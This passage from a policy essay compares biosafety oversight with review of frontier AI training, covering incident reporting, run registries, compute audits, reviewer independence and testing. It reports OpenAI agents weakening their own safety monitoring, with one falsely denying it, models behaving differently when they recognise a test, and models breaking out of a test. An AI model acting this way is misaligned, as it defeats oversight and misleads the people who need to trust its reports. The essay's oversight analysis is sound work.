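| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

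None of these rules was written to require a developer to warn a government on another continent that an agent has entered that government's systems, though ordinary data-breach laws may require this. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A breach with minor effects would probably not qualify, even if the same failure could have been much worse had it happened on a different computer.

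The definition does include some warning signs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

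The law might require a report if the behaviour was deliberate deception, but probably not if it was benign. The developer makes that judgement first, much as the University of Wisconsin decided whether a loose air hose was a potential exposure. OpenAI published these cases, so outsiders can at least argue about them. If a company reached the more comfortable conclusion, that the behaviour was benign, and published nothing, the state would have no incident to investigate unless an employee came forward.

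## Design choices for reviewing AI training and deployment

Most outside review of frontier AI is voluntary and only a few years old, so it is still fairly easy to change. The biological cases suggest what to change, but most are failures that somebody happened to expose, so they cannot show how review usually goes.

### What the biological cases share

| Case | Main weakness | How it came to light |
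|---|---|---|
| Committee minutes, 2004–2007 | Some committees had never met, and many grants had no matching record of review | Records requests and grant databases |
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | The committee approved Ebola work below the required containment level, and no reviewer considered beforehand whether the bird flu experiments should happen | The university's own question to NIH; papers sent to journals |
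| Texas A&M | The university reported an infection about a year late | Records requests |
| Boston | NIH did not know about the hybrid coronavirus, though the city did | The scientists' own paper |
| Federal panel | It saw four projects in seven years, all referred by the agency that would fund them | Government auditors |
| Commercial review board | It unanimously approved an imaginary gel | A fake application |

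In all these cases, the reviewers depended heavily on what the people under review told them. The scientist or the institution usually decided whether a project needed review, described it, and judged whether an accident was worth reporting. Outsiders often discovered problems in records kept for another purpose, such as a grant database or an accident file.

The cases differ in what triggers a review. NIH's rules apply to research at institutions it funds, the select agent rules apply to work with listed microbes, and Boston's permit rules apply to laboratories in the city. The cases also differ in legal power, though the CDC's greater power did not help its inspectors find the infection at Texas A&M.

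Most of the failures concern referral or follow-up, and fewer concern bad judgement. This may be partly because bad judgement is harder for outsiders to detect. They can easily tell from the records that a meeting didn't happen, but the minutes of a committee that misunderstood the risk look much like those of one that got it right.

### How the failures multiply

A risky project is under control only if it is referred to reviewers, they recognise the risk, and somebody makes sure the safeguards work afterwards. Suppose that 60% of risky projects are referred, reviewers recognise the risk in 70% of those, and follow-up works for 80% of the projects they recognise as risky. The share of risky projects under control is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

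| | Referred | Recognised | Followed up | Under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 70% | 80% | 34% |
| Better reviewers | 60% | 90% | 80% | 43% |
| Better referral | 95% | 70% | 80% | 53% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% |

Improving referral gives the better result here mainly because referral rises by 35 percentage points and recognition by only 20. If referral also rose by only 20 points, to 80%, the result would be 45%, barely better than the 43% from improving the reviewers. The case for starting with referral therefore depends on whether such a large improvement in referral is feasible.

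The calculation also assumes that each of the three rates can change without affecting the others, which may be wrong. The projects that escape referral could be the ones whose risks are hardest to see. If reviewers recognised only 40% of the newly referred projects, the total would be 45% instead of 53%. Extra referrals could also give reviewers too much to read. If their recognition rate fell from 70% to 44% as a result, the whole gain from better referral would disappear.

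### Earlier lessons from biosafety

Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, examined the select agent programme for lessons about AI. They chose it partly because it regulates research as well as finished products, and concluded that it was a good precedent for licensing AI development. Their evidence includes the ten registrations the programme had suspended or revoked by 2016, when it covered about 300 institutions. They also cite a review of restricted experiments, a short list of especially risky procedures that need special permission. Scientists proposed 20 of these from 2014 to 2021, and the government refused 8.

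A refusal rate of 40% is good evidence that the permission requirement has an effect. But neither figure measures how many violations the inspectors missed. The study's favourable assessment of registration draws on interviews with three former CDC officials.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya were more critical of the programme's reliance on a list of microbes, which leaves out viruses that nobody has made yet. They preferred Canada's system, which has a list of especially sensitive microbes but also licenses other work with human pathogens and requires laboratories to plan for research that could be misused. For AI, they recommended combining checklists with case-by-case risk assessment.

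In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson about judgement. The paper covers new biological data that could help an AI model design dangerous viruses. They want Congress to create an expert board whose rules would leave "little room for local, subjective decisions", and they criticise vague tests such as whether a result is "reasonably anticipated".

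The disagreement arises partly because types of virus data are easier to list than everything a general-purpose model might do. The July 2026 biology policy shows the problem with relying too much on judgement. ASPR describes it as a shift from lists to a "risk-based approach", but the policy doesn't define its key term, "substantial risk". A sensible compromise for AI is to use fixed rules to determine what gets reviewed and have experts decide the outcome of each review.

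Other comparisons are narrower. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the four biosafety levels as a model for containment that becomes stricter as AI becomes more advanced. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* is about the accidents that could follow as AI lets more people do advanced biology. It proposes requiring biosafety certification for users of models with high-risk biological abilities.

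### Registering the run

Suppose a developer plans to train a general-purpose model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run will take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the thresholds in both California's law and the EU AI Act.

In biology, the people who want to do or fund the work usually decide whether to refer it for review, as with EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus grant. To decide, they have to forecast how an altered virus will behave. The computing power a training run will use is much easier to predict, so the law could require developers to register every run above a fixed threshold, whether or not they expect the model to be dangerous.

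Size is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on the right virus data could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on novels, and a developer can add abilities to an existing model with little extra computing. The rules therefore need a second way to trigger review. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest a database of training methods and early behaviours that have previously been associated with dangerous abilities. A planned run that shared those features would be reviewed even if it was small. The database would always be somewhat out of date, so reviewers should also be able to require a review of any registered run that worries them.

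### Keeping low-risk runs out

A large developer may run thousands of small experiments a year, and a panel that had to read about all of them would have little time for the dangerous ones. The select agent programme had a mild version of this problem. Scientists sent the CDC 113 requests about possible restricted experiments from 2014 to 2021, and 93 of them (82%) did not meet the definition. Scientists are right to ask when they are unsure, but somebody has to read every request.

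NIH's draft biosafety policy would let committees delegate some lower-risk reviews, and the delegates could return difficult cases to the full committee. An AI registry could go further and accept small, routine runs automatically. One reviewer would read the plans for medium-sized runs, and the full panel would review only the largest or most unusual ones, including the hypothetical 90-day run.

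Developers would then have a reason to make a risky run look routine. Random checks help, but they need to be frequent. If a developer has disguised 10 risky runs as routine ones, checking 1% of the runs labeled routine has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Checking 10% raises the chance to about 65%. An AI rule should therefore set a minimum rate for these checks, which the July biology policy does not do for its audits.

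### Comparing the registry with computing records

A random check works only on runs that the developer has registered. An auditor can look for unregistered runs by comparing the developer's register with records of what its chips were doing, much as Hammond compared committee minutes with grant databases.

Suppose the developer has 300,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 648 million chip-hours:

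| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| The registered 90-day run | 216 |
| Serving customers | 300 |
| Smaller registered runs | 106 |
| Unexplained | 26 |

The unexplained part is only 4% of the total, but at the same speed per chip, it is enough for a run of about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. An auditor therefore needs quite precise records to rule out a hidden run of that size.

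Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see information that includes compute allocation, meaning how a company divides its computing power among projects. Computers produce much of this data automatically, which is an advantage over meeting minutes. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has records.

A dishonest developer could still label a secret training run as customer service. The two can be hard to tell apart because some training methods consist largely of running the model and scoring its answers. Auditors could make such mislabelling harder by comparing the claimed customer use with bills and traffic, and by inspecting a random sample of jobs. An honest developer might have unexplained chip-hours from poor labelling, just as an unmatched grant sometimes reflected poor minutes. The first few comparisons would probably reveal more about record-keeping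 than about secret runs, but they would give developers a reason to improve their records.

### Appointing and paying the reviewers

Someone has to review the plan for the 90-day run. If the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, it can switch to a different one next time, as clinics often can with commercial biosafety committees.

A levy on large developers would break this link while still making the industry pay. A public body would collect the money and assign reviewers to each run. Brundage and colleagues propose protections that would help under either system, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

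One proposal would leave most of the reviewing to private auditors, partly so that it doesn't depend entirely on the government's technical skill and speed. Anderson-Samways and Acharya see more promise in government inspectors, with outside experts to advise them or verify their findings, but they concede that governments have struggled to hire AI experts. If a levy paid for the reviews, officials could choose the reviewers and set the questions, and private specialists could do much of the testing.

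Many of the best-qualified people have worked for a developer or may want to. If the public body excluded them all, the remaining reviewers might not understand the plan. NIH's draft keeps the rule that biosafety committee members with a conflict of interest may answer questions but not take part in the decision. Similarly, a former employee could explain the developer's systems to the panel and leave the decision to others.

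An AI panel might also include members of the public, who would need some preparation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers free training to residents about to join biosafety committees, according to Undark.

### Safeguards, or whether to proceed

The panel could consider only whether the developer's precautions are adequate, or also whether the run should happen. Before the Madison bird flu experiments began, no reviewer considered whether they should happen.

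A panel would struggle to weigh the overall benefits of a general-purpose model, because the model might help with medicine, fraud and homework in proportions nobody can forecast. Developers could reasonably object that a few appointed experts have no special ability or right to make that judgment for everyone.

An AI panel could avoid much of this problem by asking a narrower question, whether a safer training plan would produce a similarly useful model. The federal panel for enhanced pathogens similarly had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect people. For the 90-day run, reviewers could ask why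 the developer needs such data and what the model would lose without it.

This approach has limits, because some dangerous abilities are inseparable from useful ones. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. If the expected harm from such a model were catastrophic, an elected government would have a better claim than a technical panel to decide whether to train it.

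### Advice or a power to stop

The federal pathogen panel could only advise, whereas Boston's health commission can refuse a permit or close a laboratory. An AI developer that has bought the chips and promised investors a new model has a strong incentive to ignore inconvenient advice, so the AI panel probably needs some power to stop a training run.

That power could be expensive. If each chip costs $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. A wait of 90 days, the target for reviews under the July biology policy, would cost $432 million, though the developer would presumably use the chips for other work. The review should therefore begin while the developer is still preparing the run, and the panel should have a short deadline.

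Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and an appeal to a neutral body. They point to the NIH committees that control access to genetic data. These committees can take months to reply, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. But a deadline needs a rule for what happens when the reviewers miss it. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let through any training run an overloaded panel didn't get to, while treating it as refusal would let a slow panel block a run without giving a reason. A missed deadline could count as approval for medium-sized runs, while the largest would need an explicit decision, with one short extension allowed.

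A stricter country could also fall behind foreign competitors that do not have to wait. This risk is a good argument for short reviews and few stops. It is a weaker argument against any power to stop training, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume later, so a mistaken stop would waste time but not destroy the work. OpenAI resumed training after its pause in September 2026.

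### Conditions during training and internal use

If the panel approves a training run on conditions, somebody has to notice if the developer breaks them or stops reporting. NIH apparently let nearly two years pass before it asked for EcoHealth's overdue report.

External reviewers of AI can automate much of the monitoring. They could require a set of tests at fixed points in a training run, with results sent to them and the developer at the same time. The run would pause if a score crossed an agreed limit, and the reviewers would know the same day if results failed to arrive.

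A developer could train the model to do well on the tests without making it safer. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend keeping such tests private and changing them often, because a developer that knew the questions could include them in the training data. The reviewers would therefore withhold some tests from the developer, and the developer would have to give the reviewers access to the partly trained model.

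Approval should also expire. NIH's draft would limit a biosafety committee's approval to three years, which is far too long for AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, or about ten in three years.

Even 110 days may be too long for some findings and needlessly short for others. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, partly because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Conclusions about access controls should last longer, and conclusions about who can halt a release should last longest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. For example, if the panel approved internal use because the model could not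 reach the internet, the approval would end when an engineer connected it.

Inspections can catch changes that the developer does not report. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite an analysis of about 2,250 violations at select agent laboratories, in which unannounced inspections revealed more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Inspectors may have chosen more suspicious laboratories for unannounced visits, which could explain part of the difference. Two of the former officials whom Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed said that laboratories could tidy up or alter data before a scheduled visit. For AI, the equivalent of an unannounced visit is demanding the complete logs from a randomly chosen day.

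Staff need a channel for reporting incidents directly, which NIH's draft does not provide. GovAI proposes a central register of incidents and near misses in biology that uses AI. A similar register for AI training and internal use could accept reports from individual employees.

Companies may fear that regulators or lawyers will use their reports against them. The rules could protect prompt reports of near misses from penalties and punish concealment heavily. As in NIH's draft, harmful incidents should get no such protection.

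### Release and what to publish

After the 90-day run and a period of use by staff, the developer wants to release the model. The panel can approve a hosted service for a limited period, but approval to publish the weights is permanent in practice. The panel should therefore require stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights, including tests of what the model can do after someone retrains it to remove its safeguards.

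The panel also has to decide what to make public. HHS disclosed so little about its pathogen panel that outsiders could not tell whether the four reviews were any good. The AI panel could publish its decision and conditions, the reviewers' names and financial interests, and any recommendations that the developer rejected. OpenAI published a list of rejected recommendations for its gpt-oss models.

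The report should also state how much the reviewers saw and who chose the tests. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that outside evaluators' access varies by developer and that companies often define the scope of testing themselves. Without those details, a reader could not tell whether a favourable result came from a thorough review or a brief one.

Some findings, such as an exact method for bypassing a safeguard, would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. Companies might abuse redactions, as UNC Chapel Hill did with its accident reports, so the reviewers should decide what to remove after hearing the company's reasons.

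Reviewers might also write blandly if they know the public will read their work. Boston University's published minutes record specific demands on scientists, which suggests that this is not inevitable. But the minutes come from one institution, and outsiders don't know what members chose not to say.

### Testing the panel

Nothing in the process described so far shows whether the panel would notice a dangerous run. GAO's fake gel was a good test for review boards, but a fake AI company would not fool the panel, which would know every developer with 100,000 chips. The testers would need a real developer's help to plant a flawed plan among the real ones.

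A separate team could also test several groups of reviewers by training a small model to hide a dangerous ability and giving each group an identical copy. Biologists cannot safely make a dangerous virus and send it to several committees for the same purpose.

Reviewers would have to agree in advance to receive some fake cases without being told which ones. The tests would take time away from real reviews, and the planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones. A few dozen cases a year would still provide useful evidence of gross failures. If the reviewers caught all 20 planted flaws, their true success rate on similar flaws would probably be at least 86%. If they caught only 12, the public body should look for better tests or better reviewers.

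### Where AI differs from biology

Very few companies develop frontier AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published a frontier safety policy, whereas NIH had 444 registered biosafety committees in 2006. A regulator could realistically examine every frontier developer in depth, which NIH never did with its committees. But a small group of reviewers that deals with the same few companies every year may become too friendly with them. Outsiders also could not learn much from comparing incident rates across so few companies.

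AI also has no agreed equivalent of biosafety levels. A laboratory that wants to work at BSL-3 can look up the facilities, equipment and practices it needs. AI companies' own frameworks are often less exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50% for how precisely it defined its containment measures. Anthropic had set out detailed requirements for its lower security level but described the higher level, which applied to its latest models, more through general outcomes and examples.

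NIH's draft would forbid a biosafety committee from approving work with a new microbe that has no established containment level until NIH sets one. If AI reviewers applied that rule literally, they could not approve any frontier run. They could instead require the strictest precautions that any developer already uses, then relax them as evidence accumulates. Developers would complain that this punishes the most careful company by making its precautions the minimum for everyone, but that company would no longer be at a disadvantage against less careful rivals.

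Containment for AI also has to prevent copying. A biosafety cabinet keeps a microbe in one place, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched. The developer may not notice the theft and cannot delete the stolen copy. Security against theft therefore matters as soon as a partly trained model becomes dangerous, well before anyone considers releasing it.

AI reviewers can test the system they are judging, which in one important respect makes their task easier than a biosafety committee's. A committee often has to assess a virus that does not exist yet, and making the virus to test it would create the danger. A 2010 National Research Council report concluded that scientists would need decades or more to predict a microbe's dangerous traits from its genes reliably enough for regulation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who cite the report, feared that AI abilities would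 be similarly hard to predict, and suggested pausing development when nobody could assess the risk. Reviewers can make that problem more manageable by testing partly trained models, which lets them check a forecast before the training run ends.

The tests can still miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test. Reviewers who test a powerful model therefore need strong containment of their own.
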